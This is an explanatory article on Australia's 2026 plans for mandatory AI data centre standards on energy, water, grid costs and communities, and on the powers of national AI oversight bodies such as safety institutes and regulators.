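# Mandatory standards for AI data centres and national AI oversight bodies

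## What are AI infrastructure standards and national AI oversight bodies?

AI infrastructure is the data centres, chips, power and cooling that companies use to train and run AI models. AI infrastructure standards are rules, or sometimes only requests, about how companies build and operate it. They cover questions such as who pays for new power lines, how much water the cooling uses, and whether nearby residents have a say. National AI oversight bodies are government units that deal with AI itself, particularly frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They range from small policy teams that draft papers for ministers to regulators that can fine a company.

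A "standard" can be a measuring method, a voluntary guideline or a law, and a body with "AI safety" in its name may have no power over any AI company.

### Inside an AI data centre

A data centre is a warehouse-like building full of computers in racks, plus the equipment that keeps them running. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Energy demand from AI* that servers, the machines that do the computing, use about 60% of a data centre's electricity on average, storage about 5% and networking equipment up to 5%. Cooling's share ranges from about 7% at an efficient site of the largest class to over 30% at a less efficient one that a company runs for its own use. Batteries and backup generators rarely run, but the site needs them to get through power cuts.

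AI data centres differ from other data centres mostly in their chips. AI servers add accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), to the general-purpose processors found in ordinary servers. Accelerators carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once. AI servers use more power per rack than ordinary servers, and the chips turn nearly all of it into heat. Many operators remove the heat by evaporating water, so a data centre can compete with a town for water.

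The company that owns a data centre is often not the company that makes the AI running there. *Data centres* (Clark, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, distinguishes between enterprise data centres, which one organisation runs for itself; co-location sites, where an operator rents out space; and the "hyperscale" facilities of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Specialised AI data centres are a further category. At a co-location site, a rule that binds the operator does not automatically bind the tenant whose model is on the machines.

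### Training a model and running it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer passes text or other data through the model, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The developer repeats this for weeks or months. Training uses thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so developers want them close together on fast links. Running the model, called inference, uses the parameters to answer requests without changing them. Each request is small and independent of the others, so a company can spread the work over many sites.

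Engineers measure compute, the amount of calculation needed to train or run an AI model, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, where tokens are the word fragments in the training data, and running the model takes 2 × parameters FLOP for each token it reads or writes. (If a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, only those count.) Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the training run uses as much compute as about 30 billion answers. A service with a billion users who each ask three questions a day would use that much in ten days.

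Training a model is a single enormous job done in one or a few places, while running it is a continuous load that can easily outgrow training. The two overlap, because a growing part of training consists of letting the model attempt tasks and scoring the results, and most of that computing is spent running the model. The same chips can often do both.

### Why governments count in megawatts

Clark explains that the industry usually measures a data centre's capacity by the maximum power it can draw, because that determines how much IT equipment it can support. The most important version of this figure for regulation is connection capacity, which is the maximum power, in megawatts (MW), that the site may take from the electricity network.

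A megawatt measures the rate of energy use, so a 100 MW data centre running at full power for a year would use about 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the consumption of all the world's data centres at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of global electricity demand. According to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*, a typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest under construction will use 20 times as much. Britain's data centres have a combined capacity of roughly 2,000 MW, by Clark's figures, and the government has designated zones that can each support sites of over 500 MW.

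Megawatts are a practical measure for data centre rules because a developer must request a grid connection before building, so the figure is available early and outsiders can check it. Megawatts also reflect the strain a data centre puts on the grid. The AEMC, which makes the rules for Australia's electricity market, has proposed technical requirements for data centres of 30 MW or more that connect to local distribution networks, arguing that this threshold matches the risk to the grid.

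Measuring data centres in megawatts has weaknesses. Some figures cover the whole site, while others, such as those in *Estimate of Data Centre Capacity* from DSIT, the British technology department, cover only the IT equipment. The two differ a lot at a site where cooling takes 30% of the power. Megawatts also don't show what the computers are doing. A hall that trains a frontier model can have the same power connection as one that streams video, and the same connection supports more FLOP as chips become more efficient.

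### Three things called a "standard"

Water efficiency is a good test case because it is the aim of a technical standard, a voluntary expectation and a planned legal duty.

A technical standard is an agreed way to define, measure or build something. Standards bodies publish them, and companies may ignore them unless a law or a contract brings them in. In the standard numbered 30134-9, ISO/IEC (2022), the two main international standards bodies, defined a ratio for data centres, water usage effectiveness (WUE). In its simplest form:

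WUE = litres of water consumed in a year ÷ kilowatt-hours used by the IT equipment in that year

IT equipment that draws a steady 50 MW uses 438 million kilowatt-hours a year. At a WUE of 1 litre per kilowatt-hour, the site consumes 438 million litres of water a year, or 1.2 megalitres a day. The standard covers how to measure, calculate, report and interpret WUE but sets no maximum, so an operator with a very poor ratio can still comply fully.

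A voluntary expectation is a published government request that carries no legal penalty. In March 2026 the Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) included one on water, with no numerical target. Operators "should" minimise their water use, choose non-potable water where possible, pay their share of the infrastructure and report openly on how much they consume.

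Developers still have an incentive to meet the expectations, because federal assessors will give priority to the proposals that match them most closely. Energy-intensive proposals that do not match them will lose that priority. Britain introduced a similar incentive in October 2026 with its voluntary Data Centre Covenant. Clark reports that "strategic" data centres that pass the covenant's tests get help towards a quicker grid connection. Developers can wait years for a connection, and losing a place in that queue might well hurt them more than a modest fine, so the pressure to comply is stronger than "voluntary" suggests.

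A mandatory standard is a requirement set by or under a law, and breaching it can lead to a penalty or the loss of a permission. In July 2026, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised such a standard in *AI in Australia's interests*, under which large data centres would be legally required to be "as water efficient as possible". According to Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026), the September consultation added that operators would have to prioritise efficient cooling, use non-potable or recycled water, and show that they can cope with drought. The government plans to legislate in early 2027.

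"As efficient as possible" is too vague for a court to apply. A hypothetical enforceable version might require a data centre with a connection capacity above 100 MW to keep its annual WUE, measured under ISO/IEC 30134-9, at or below a stated figure, report the result each year, and pay a penalty if it fails. The technical standard provides the measurement method, and parliament or a minister sets the WUE limit, the capacity threshold and the penalty.

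Cooling systems that evaporate less water often use more electricity, so a strict water limit on its own may increase power demand. To avoid this, *What does a good data centre future look like?*, a commentary in the Hindustan Times, proposes that the law require data centres to earn the top rating for both energy and water under Australia's national rating system for buildings. The system already rates data centres on energy and is developing a water standard.

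Rules do not always fit into one category. The data centre guidelines that New South Wales published in August 2026 are not legislation, but Mondaq's *New South Wales* describes how a developer's commitments under them become binding conditions of its planning consent. A legal duty may also fall on someone other than the company. In Scotland, as SPICe Spotlight's *Data centres* (2026) notes, planning authorities must notify ministers of any valid application for a data centre above 50 MW, but the developer has nothing extra to do.

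### Three kinds of national body

A coordinating office is a unit inside government that aligns the work of ministries and drafts policy but has no power over companies. Australia's Office of AI, which the prime minister set up in his own department in July 2026, is an example. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the office's job as coordinating the design of the data centre framework and bringing together AI work already under way across government. Such an office can still matter a good deal because it influences what goes into the law.

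An AI safety institute is a technical body that tests models and researches their risks, usually with the developers' consent. Britain founded the first, now called the UK AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and other governments copied the design. The OECD policy database entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists the UK institute's core work as evaluating frontier models before and after release, building testing tools and publishing methods. Australia announced its own institute in November 2025. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton gave it the tasks of evaluating emerging capabilities, sharing information and supporting "timely actions" against risks, though others are responsible for taking those actions.

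A regulator has statutory power to make companies comply and to penalise them. Statutory power is granted by an act of a parliament or congress, rather than by agreement. In November 2026 the Australian government said it would create a regulator for frontier AI. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the regulator would handle enforcement and the safety institute would supply technical expertise.

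A body's name is a poor guide to which kind it is. The "standards" in the name of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are voluntary technical standards, and the centre does not regulate. A safer guide is what a body can do when a company refuses to cooperate.

### A ladder of powers

| Power | What the body can do | What happens if a company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give ministers, agencies or companies its view | Nothing |
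| Coordinate | Align ministries and draft policy | Nothing; the power works only inside government |
| Test by consent | Examine a model that the developer chooses to share | No test takes place |
| Demand information | Require incident reports, safety plans or records | The company breaks the law |
| Demand access to a model | Require the developer to let officials or outside experts test it | The company breaks the law |
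| Order a halt | Stop a training run, a release or a service already on sale | The company breaks the law, and the risk continues until it complies |
| Impose penalties | Fine the company, or ask a court to | Courts can enforce payment |

The big step for an oversight body is from testing by consent to demanding information, because a body that can demand information or has stronger powers needs a statute. A government can set up a body that at most tests by consent through an administrative decision and staff it within months.

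When an oversight body relies on consent, the developer decides which version of a model to share, how early and with how much access. Companies can still have good reasons to cooperate, such as free expert testing and a wish to avoid regulation. The OECD entry names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers whose models the British institute evaluates. But a body that relies on consent cannot make a company with something to hide share its models.

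An incident report contains what the company noticed and chose to write down, whereas direct access lets testers find problems the company missed. Under the Australian proposal, frontier AI companies would have to both notify the government rapidly of incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models. Piper Alderman's account of the announcement mentions "significant penalties" but no power to order a halt. Regulators in other industries routinely have that power. In March 2019, aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, without waiting to determine who was at fault.

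The order of the ladder is a convention, and a body can hold a high power without the ones below it. Penalties are at the top because they back up the other powers, although a halt can cost a company far more than a fine. Without a penalty, a demand for information is in effect a request. A body higher on the ladder does not necessarily understand AI better. An institute with no statutory powers may know a model much better than a regulator that can fine the model's maker but employs nobody able to test it.

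Australia plans to cover both data centres and frontier AI in its AI standards. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), the September consultation paper from the prime minister's department, has one chapter on requirements for large data centres and another on conditions for AI training. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reported that the government will include the new regulator in its AI bills. The reason for combining the two subjects is largely practical. A company that wants to train a frontier model in Australia needs a large data centre there, so the government can attach safety conditions, such as incident reporting, to an activity it is already preparing to authorise. A government could also legislate on data centres' water and power without regulating AI models.

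## Why would a government make data centre standards compulsory?

In 2025, Australia dropped proposed rules on risky uses of AI, which would have applied wherever the computers were. The rules it promised in July 2026 instead cover data centres.

### Australia's change of course

In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. A Senate inquiry similarly asked for a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*.

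The government dropped the proposal in 2025. In December, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) made existing laws the basis for dealing with AI's risks and left existing regulators in charge. The legal scholars Goldenfein, Weatherall and Parker called this "a major reversal" in *Australia full speed ahead on AI train*. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, agreed with the government. Its inquiry report *Harnessing data and digital technology* recommended AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, because badly designed rules could hold back a technology that might speed up productivity growth.

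Data centres were an exception. Since 2023, companies had announced Australian projects that could grow to more than $100 billion, and the government promised in the plan to set national principles for data centres. It published these on 23 March 2026 as the voluntary Expectations.

On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in a speech at the University of Sydney that the government would turn the expectations into a single "clear, consistent and mandatory" framework. Large data centres would have to pay for their grid connections, minimise their water use and put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out (the net-generator rule). Albanese compared AI with social media, on which he thought the world should have acted a decade earlier. He also promised restraint, saying that trying to legislate for every risk could mean "Australia missing out on investment altogether".

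Albanese then needed the states' support because they control most planning decisions. On 26 August National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets the state and territory leaders, agreed that governments need to manage the effects of large data centres on energy, water and land, and that the federal government would work with the states on consistent mandatory standards. But the federal government had to compromise. InDaily Queensland's *States win data centre renewables power play* (2026) reported that Queensland and the Northern Territory had refused a renewables-only rule and had won the right to use coal and gas. The Australian Greens' *PM's data centre backflip is a climate and energy disaster* (2026) called for a moratorium on data centres until the standards were ready.

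The government consulted on the details in September and, according to the Kyabram Free Press, planned to release draft legislation by the end of the year. Neither a bill nor final standards had appeared by 5 December 2026. By then a joint parliamentary committee had gone further and recommended a licensing scheme to enforce the standards, without specifying who would need a licence or who would issue it, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

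Albanese's case for compulsory standards is roughly as follows. Data centres push costs onto other people, and operators can ignore a request. Governments have the most influence before construction starts, and they share the relevant powers, so they should act soon and together. Australia also needs computing capacity on its own soil. Some of these claims support compulsion much better than others.

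### Costs that fall on other people

A network company that builds a power line recovers the cost over decades through charges on its customers. This works well enough when demand grows gradually. *Managing the data centre boom*, a guide by the law firm Clayton Utz to proposals in New South Wales, explains that the system was not designed for the sudden jump in demand that a large data centre creates. Suppose a network spends $400 million on lines and substations for one site and recovers only half from the operator. If two million other customers cover the rest, each pays $100, and more if the data centre closes early or never uses the capacity its operator requested.

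Australia's data centres are expected to use much more electricity. The National AI Plan estimated that they used about 4 TWh from the main eastern grid in 2024, or 2% of the power it supplied, and projected that their consumption would triple by 2030. In August 2026 the market operator, AEMO, forecast that their share of the grid's power would rise from about 3% to 13% by 2036. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the 2036 amount is about as much as all the homes in New South Wales and Victoria use today. AEMO had previously not expected data centres to use that much until after 2050.

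A data centre that draws steady power and pays its full network charges can lower other people's bills, because it shares the fixed cost of existing lines. Whether rising demand shifts costs to other customers depends on the pricing rules, which regulators can change without an AI law. New South Wales, for example, has asked its pricing tribunal to review what data centres pay for water. Stephen King, a commissioner at the Productivity Commission, accepts that the public should not pay for data centres' infrastructure. But in *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions*, King (2026) wants the new standards to be "targeted and proportionate" and warns that they cannot solve every policy problem.

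Better pricing works less well for the combined effect of many sites than for costs that a regulator can trace to one site. According to CNA's *Australia data centre inquiry finds inadequate checks, stops short of moratorium*, a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry found in November 2026 that planners assess data centres mainly one at a time, although many of their effects add up. For example, ten sites could each pass a water test even if the local supply couldn't support all ten.

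Some of the burden of data centres does not appear on a bill. Kuang's *Australia is changing course on AI* quotes Lizzie O'Shea, chair of the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, who argued that prioritising data centres takes capacity away from building homes and renewable energy projects. Making an operator pay for its substation does not increase the number of electricians available for that other work. The cost argument therefore supports rules on how many data centres an area can take, as well as compulsory charges. The July speech was vaguer about such rules.

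### What voluntary requests can achieve

The March expectations offered developers priority in federal assessments, which only helps those whose projects need one. Alex Hoysted of the Carbon Zero Initiative told The National Account that states handle most data centre approvals, and wanted more federal oversight of them. Voluntary standards also put operators that follow them at a disadvantage. A company that pays for a new wind farm and batteries has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, and a law that applies to both removes the competitor's advantage.

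Kimberlee Weatherall, a scholar who had criticised the 2025 reversal, was not surprised by the July announcement. She told Information Age that aspirations and voluntary standards were plainly not achieving much.

It is hard to know whether Weatherall is right about the data centre expectations. Less than four months passed between their publication and the July speech, too short a time to see how they would have affected projects that take years to plan and build. Some operators already do much of what the government wants. The National AI Plan describes an Australian company, CDC, whose closed-loop cooling uses almost no water. CDC's example makes a strict water rule look achievable, but it is little guide to what less willing operators would do.

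Some of the proposed obligations were already binding without a federal law. *Nine governments, one rulebook* (Mansour, Webb and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company that runs New South Wales's transmission network makes several of them a condition of connecting to it. Few large data centres can do without a grid connection, so such a condition can be as effective as a statute. The argument that voluntary requests fail therefore supports binding rules of some kind, but it does not settle whether Canberra should write them.

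### Leverage before construction

Albanese said that governments could not let companies build "whatever they want, wherever they want" and then try to reopen negotiations. He is surely right about location and design. During planning, a developer can change the cooling system or choose a site with more water fairly cheaply. After construction, changing the cooling system requires an expensive refit, and the site can't be changed.

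When the bargaining is about money, however, the host government's position improves once the investor has built. Before construction, a company can take its investment to another country. Afterwards it owns a building worth billions that it cannot move, and the government can raise its charges. Political economists call this the obsolescing bargain. Investors know about it, so they look for firm commitments in advance. Niloufer Selvadurai, a professor of technology law at Macquarie University, made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION*, a collection of responses to the July speech. She wrote that technology companies want predictable approvals and "regulatory certainty" as well as tax incentives. Binding rules can therefore attract investment if companies believe the rules will last.

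Rules that last may also go out of date. A water limit set in 2027 could be too lax by 2030 if cooling improves, and a limit written for one kind of cooling may make no sense for another. Albanese's answer was a framework with the "flexibility to keep pace with change". Governments usually do this by putting the general duty in an act and letting a minister or regulator update the numerical limits, but those updates can change the terms on which a company invested.

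K&L Gates' *Victoria* (2026) explains that the state of Victoria will review its data centre requirements as technology develops, without changing them unpredictably for projects already under way. This compromise protects investors, but a project that starts under weak rules may stay under them for a long time.

The Australian government argued in July 2026 that it had to act before companies built, but then planned to legislate in 2027. In November, a data centre planned by the developer NextDC and OpenAI was among the projects awaiting approval in New South Wales. Joe Rafalowicz of Greenpeace called the delay "a betrayal of Australian communities", and green groups wanted a halt to approvals until binding rules were in place. The New South Wales committee voted 6 to 1 against recommending a halt. A halt would preserve the government's leverage but delay investment that most Australian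 governments want.

### One rulebook or one more layer

Albanese argued that different levels of government have overlapping powers over the land, electricity and water that data centres need. After National Cabinet he told reporters that the country would not have "eight different systems". King supports a national approach because it stops one state from gaining the benefits of data centres, or avoiding their burdens, through rules that harm the country as a whole. A state could, for instance, attract a data centre with lax energy rules while households across the border, on the same grid, paid higher prices.

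But the federal law will not replace the state rules. National Cabinet agreed that it should "complement, not duplicate" state planning and approvals. Mansour and colleagues take this to mean that developers will have to meet the federal standards and obtain the usual state approvals. This arrangement saves time only if a state accepts proof of compliance with the federal standard instead of asking for separate proof.

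Two states acted before national standards were in place. New South Wales announced its framework on 17 August, nine days before National Cabinet met, and Victoria published its plan in September. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Data Centre Regulation In Australia* (2026) notes that Victoria recognises the need for consistency with the national standards once governments agree on them, so its plan may converge with them.

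Energy law is another source of overlap. According to Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026), energy ministers agreed in July to work on rules that would make data centres offset their demand with new renewable generation and firm capacity, meaning supply available when solar and wind are not. Queensland and the Northern Territory dissented. The same duty could end up in the electricity market rules, the AI act or both.

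The August concession on coal and gas weakens the case for a single rulebook more than the paperwork does. Australia's constitution does not include electricity or town planning among the subjects on which the federal parliament can legislate, although parliament can regulate companies. The energy minister, Chris Bowen, had maintained that the federal government could override states that would not require new renewable power, but Mansour and colleagues say it is unclear whether it could. Albanese got all eight states and territories to agree by being flexible about the source of power, one of the most expensive parts of the framework. A developer who prefers gas may now have a reason to choose Queensland over New South Wales, and national standards were supposed to prevent that kind of competition.

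### Dependence on foreign suppliers

On sovereignty, Albanese argued that a country that always depends on "someone else, somewhere else" will always be vulnerable. Cori Stewart, who runs the Australian robotics centre ARM Hub, told Information Age that without sovereign AI, access could disappear "at the flick of a switch". The worry is reasonable. King notes that the US government had recently moved to limit access to frontier models, and the joint parliamentary committee recorded evidence that even close allies' export controls can affect what Australia is able to use.

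More data centres in Australia would solve only part of this problem. A data centre in Sydney that runs an American company's model on American-designed chips still depends on the United States for the next generation of both. Australian law applies to the building, so the government could require the operator to reserve some capacity for local users. But Fan Yang of Melbourne Law School complained in the Science Media Centre's collection that the July speech did not address whether Australia could trust Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to provide its infrastructure and models.

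Critics disagree about what else Australia should do. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* proposes a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI companies and data centre operators to pay for public computing infrastructure. King sees no need for an "expensive, duplicative Aussie-AI model" and would rather secure supply through agreements with other middle powers.

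Dependence is a reason to have more data centres, but strict rules may lead to fewer. Dependence supports compulsory standards only where they secure something for Australia that the market would not provide. One possible example is a requirement that significant projects set aside computing capacity for public-interest uses, which the committee suggested the government consider.

### Would companies build elsewhere?

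Industry responses to the July plan ranged from cautious to doubtful. Belinda Dennett, who heads the industry body Data Centres Australia, said "the detail will matter" in whether the laws attract or deter investment. In CRN's *Industry responds to Government's proposed AI standards and data centre rules*, Derek Ingram of the technology firm Redd said the restrictions, together with the hot climate, would keep Australia from becoming the natural home of the biggest data centres, but he thought it could instead lead in designing more efficient ones.

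Australia has limited leverage because it is a small part of the market. Its data centres took 4 TWh from the main grid in 2024, around 1% of what the world's data centres use. Its leverage also depends on what a data centre is for. A company that runs a model for Australian banks or hospitals may need to keep their data in the country, and nearby computers respond slightly faster. But a company can train a model almost anywhere with enough power and chips. If the rules are too strict, Australia will probably lose training projects first, which Albanese said he was "serious about attracting".

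Anthropic's plans are an early test. Kuang reports that the company had lobbied for clarity on copyright in connection with a $21.6 billion investment. Daswin De Silva, who works on data analytics at La Trobe University, understood the investment to depend on an exemption that would let developers train models on copyrighted material. He expected the big American laboratories to "dictate many of the terms locally". Albanese refused to weaken copyright, and the Media Entertainment and Arts Alliance, a union for journalists and performers, approved. Anthropic replied that it respected the announcement and would take its responsibility to meet the new requirements seriously. This reply does not guarantee that it will build, but the company did not withdraw.

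The dispute was about copyright, and the rules on power and water may matter less to such a company. Chips usually make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, and a developer pays much the same for them in any country. A duty to fund new power generation raises the cost, but it may not change where the company builds, especially if the company would have needed new generation anyway. Delay could be more expensive, because chips lose value while the data centre waits for a grid connection.

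Having no rules can drive investment away too. A developer had already withdrawn a smaller project because residents of one Sydney suburb objected so strongly. Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, argued in the July announcement that AI needs a "clear and enforceable social licence", and developers facing local opposition might agree. O'Shea worried that the government would use the standards to speed up approvals, which could deepen the mistrust. King worried that the government would keep adding "nice-to-have conditions" until companies went elsewhere. The government could avoid both problems with a short list of strict obligations, but by September it was also consulting on skills, research and copyright.

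## What would Australia's standards require of a data centre?

The September 2026 consultation paper proposes duties for large data centres on energy, grid costs, water, community engagement and skills. It also asks what conditions companies that train frontier AI in Australia should meet. Submissions closed on 9 October. Few of the duties include numbers yet. The energy duties are the most developed because the rule-maker, AEMC, had already given ministers a possible design in July, in *Data centre energy obligation* (2026).

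### Three tiers

The paper sorts data centres by their "ultimate" connection capacity, the most power a site will be able to draw once fully built. According to Mondaq (2026), the standards would not apply to sites below 30 MW. Sites from 30 to 100 MW would face baseline requirements, which the government has yet to define. The substantial requirements would apply to sites above 100 MW and to portfolios totalling 150 MW or more.

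Because the test uses ultimate capacity, a developer could not avoid the stricter rules by opening a 60 MW hall and adding two more later. The portfolio test prevents a developer from avoiding them by splitting a 160 MW project into two 80 MW ones. It also covers a company that owns several mid-sized sites, which makes sense for costs that add up across a region. The legislation will have to define a portfolio, because joint ventures and leased buildings could be counted either way.

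The requirements could increase sharply at 100 MW. A company with a single 101 MW site would have to offset all its electricity use, while a company with a single 99 MW site doesn't yet know whether it would have to offset any. The thresholds do match those in the AEMC's draft technical rules. PV Tech's *Australia’s AEMC proposes new standards to prevent data centre blackouts* (2026) explains that those rules would apply automatically from 100 MW and at the network company's discretion below that.

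A site too small for the federal standards may still face state rules. The New South Wales bill on grid connections covers facilities that can draw 5 MW or more, according to PV Tech's *Australia’s data centre energy rules take shape as AEMC publishes framework*.

### New renewable supply and certificates

The consultation paper turns the net-generator rule into two duties. An operator would have to bring forward enough new renewable generation to offset all its demand, and would have to retire renewable electricity certificates equal to its annual consumption. Each certificate represents one megawatt-hour (MWh) of renewable generation, and retiring it means cancelling it so nobody else can claim that energy. The generation doesn't need to be on site, so an operator could pay for a wind farm hundreds of kilometres away.

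Mondaq reports that operators could get the certificates through power purchase agreements, the spot market or an electricity retailer. These routes differ in how much they help new generators get built. A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract for a generator's output, which a wind farm developer can use to get a bank loan. A spot purchase gives the developer no such contract, and the certificate could come from a wind farm that has been running for years. Hannam (2026) reported in *Massive loophole* that the paper had raised doubts about the government's determination to power new data centres with renewables.

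The AEMC design would accept certificates only from new generators, so the certificate price should rise until it is high enough to get new projects built. For example, if a wind farm needs $80 per MWh to be viable and expects to sell its electricity for $60, a certificate price of $20 would close the gap. The AEMC expects that even a small increase in demand for certificates could make some projects viable.

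A new generator doesn't necessarily add to the generation already planned, though. The July plan called for generation on top of the existing renewable rollout, according to PV Tech's *Australia to legally require large data centres to become net-generators*. But the AEMC suggests that the scheme could require certificates from projects in the Capacity Investment Scheme, through which the federal government already guarantees part of the revenue of new generators. A data centre that bought those certificates might be paying for a wind farm that would have been built anyway. That would save the government money but offset little of the data centre's demand.

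The location of the new generation is also unsettled. Energy ministers wanted it in the same state as the data centre, which helps the local grid but costs more if the best wind or solar sites are elsewhere. The August concession let Queensland and the Northern Territory use coal and gas, and W.Media's *Australia agrees national data centre framework, but energy rules remain open* (2026) noted at the time that governments had left questions about the source of the energy for later. A Queensland site could perhaps run on gas and buy certificates from a wind farm in Victoria. That might satisfy both the concession and the September paper, but few people would say the site runs on renewables.

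### A worked example

Take an imaginary data centre with a connection capacity of 120 MW that runs at 80% of that on average. (This is an illustration, and the figures do not come from the consultation paper.) It draws 96 MW on average, so over the 8,760 hours of a year it uses:

120 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours ≈ 841,000 MWh

The operator would have to retire about 841,000 certificates a year. The size of the wind or solar farm needed to supply them depends on the farm's capacity factor, which is its average output divided by its maximum output.

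Wind at a 35% capacity factor: 96 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 274 MW

Solar at a 25% capacity factor: 96 ÷ 0.25 = 384 MW

Either farm would balance the site's consumption over the year. The balance in a single hour can look very different, as these made-up but plausible hours show for a steady demand of 96 MW:

| Hour | Output of 274 MW wind farm | Wind balance | Output of 384 MW solar farm | Solar balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
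| Windy night | 250 MW | 154 MW surplus | 0 MW | 96 MW shortfall |
| Calm, sunny midday | 20 MW | 76 MW shortfall | 350 MW | 254 MW surplus |
| Calm evening | 20 MW | 76 MW shortfall | 0 MW | 96 MW shortfall |

The solar farm produces nothing for about half the hours of the year, and the site then takes its power from whatever else is running, which at night in eastern Australia often includes coal. A yearly balance therefore doesn't guarantee clean power, or even enough power, in each hour. The risk of a shortage is greatest on calm evenings, when there is little wind or sun and households are cooking and heating or cooling their homes.

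When the wind farm sends its surplus 154 MW to other customers at night, coal and gas plants can burn less, which may cancel much of the pollution from the hours of shortfall. Surplus solar at midday helps less, because rooftop panels already supply so much of the grid then that solar farms often have to cut their output.

As a partial fix, the AEMC proposes dividing the day into periods such as peak and off-peak and requiring certificates from the same period as the consumption. If the peak ran from 4 pm to 9 pm, the imaginary site would need about 175,000 of its certificates from those five hours. Its solar farm would generate few of them, so the operator would have to buy wind certificates or help pay for storage. This is simpler than matching every hour, but it still relies on averages, so certificates from windy evenings in August could cover consumption on calm evenings in June.

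PV Tech cites a forecast that national data centre demand will grow from 3 TWh to 30 TWh by 2035. By the same arithmetic, offsetting all that growth with wind at a 35% capacity factor would take about 8,800 MW of new wind farms.

### What firming adds

*Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) lists batteries, pumped hydro and natural gas among the options for firm supply. A battery that could run the imaginary site for four hours would hold 384 MWh, enough for the calm evening. Three days without wind would take 6,912 MWh, or 18 such batteries. Gas or hydro would probably be cheaper for gaps that long, but if the site used gas, not all of its power would be clean.

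Under the AEMC proposal, each new data centre would have to prove to the Australian Energy Regulator, which enforces the electricity market's rules, that "firm" contracts cover its load. The regulator would give a contract with a wind farm a low firmness score, because the wind farm's output at a given hour can't be guaranteed. An on-site battery or an ability to cut demand would count, but diesel generators outside the market might count for little or nothing.

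A firm contract is only a financial arrangement, so a data centre could sign one with an existing gas plant and add a large load to the grid without adding any supply. The AEMC would therefore require a portion of the contracts to be with new generators or storage. It has not said how large a portion, and states might be able to lower the required coverage or opt out.

An operator that failed to get enough firm contracts would pay a penalty and would be among the first to lose power during load shedding, when the market operator cuts off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Hannam (2026), in *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off*, reported in October on energy minister Chris Bowen's proposal to change the market rules. Load shedding is rare in Australia, and an operator with its own diesel generators might accept being cut off early, so the financial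 penalty would have to provide most of the pressure to get firm contracts.

### Lower demand at peaks

The consultation paper would also require large data centres to manage their consumption at peak times. If the imaginary site cut its load by a quarter on a hot evening, it would free 24 MW. How easily it could do this depends on its workload. A developer can save its progress in a training run, pause for two hours and resume, though this leaves expensive chips idle, but a hospital's records system has to keep running. At a co-location site, the operator may not control the machines, so its contracts would need to let it ask tenants to cut back.

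Operators told the AEMC that they differ greatly in how flexible their power use can be. The AEMC prefers to reward flexibility, mainly with a faster grid connection, which it thinks developers value highly. Large data centres would have to register with AEMO, the market operator, and might have to send it live data on their power use. AEMO could then direct them to reduce demand in an emergency. The September paper makes peak management a duty, so the government will have to decide how large a cut to require and how often.

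### Paying for the grid

Under the proposed standards, a large data centre must not raise transmission, network or other utility costs for other users. The heading in the PM&C paper is looser and refers to "no net costs on consumers and communities". In a dispute, an operator might use the word "net" to argue that its steady payments towards the existing network outweigh the cost of a new line.

New South Wales has proposed an entry bond of $30,000 per MW for anyone who applies for a connection, plus a major network upgrade fee of $200,000 per MW in the Sydney, Newcastle and Wollongong area and $100,000 per MW elsewhere (Corrs, 2026). The imaginary 120 MW site would need a bond of $3.6 million and pay a fee of $24 million in that area or $12 million elsewhere. The bond is meant to deter speculative applications, including duplicates (Mallesons, 2026). Developers would also have to guarantee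 payment for the capacity the network makes available to them, whether they use it or not.

That guarantee may be the most valuable of these measures for households, because an upfront fee covers only part of the risk of unused lines and substations. The federal government could adopt similar charges, or it could leave them to the states and check only that each site covers its own costs.

### Water, communities and skills

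The remaining duties are vaguer. Operators would have to use water efficiently and pay for any extra water infrastructure they need. The water duty can conflict with the peak-demand duty, because cooling that saves water tends to use more electricity on hot afternoons, when the grid is under strain. A regulator would need to assess the two duties together.

An operator would have to demonstrate "meaningful engagement" with affected communities, First Nations peoples and councils, and show that it has used local suppliers and avoided sensitive areas. The engagement duty concerns the process, so a data centre could still go ahead if the operator consulted residents properly and almost all of them objected. In its submission to a separate Senate inquiry, the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026) called for local councils to have a veto. A veto would make engagement matter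 much more, but it would also let one council block a project that benefits the whole state.

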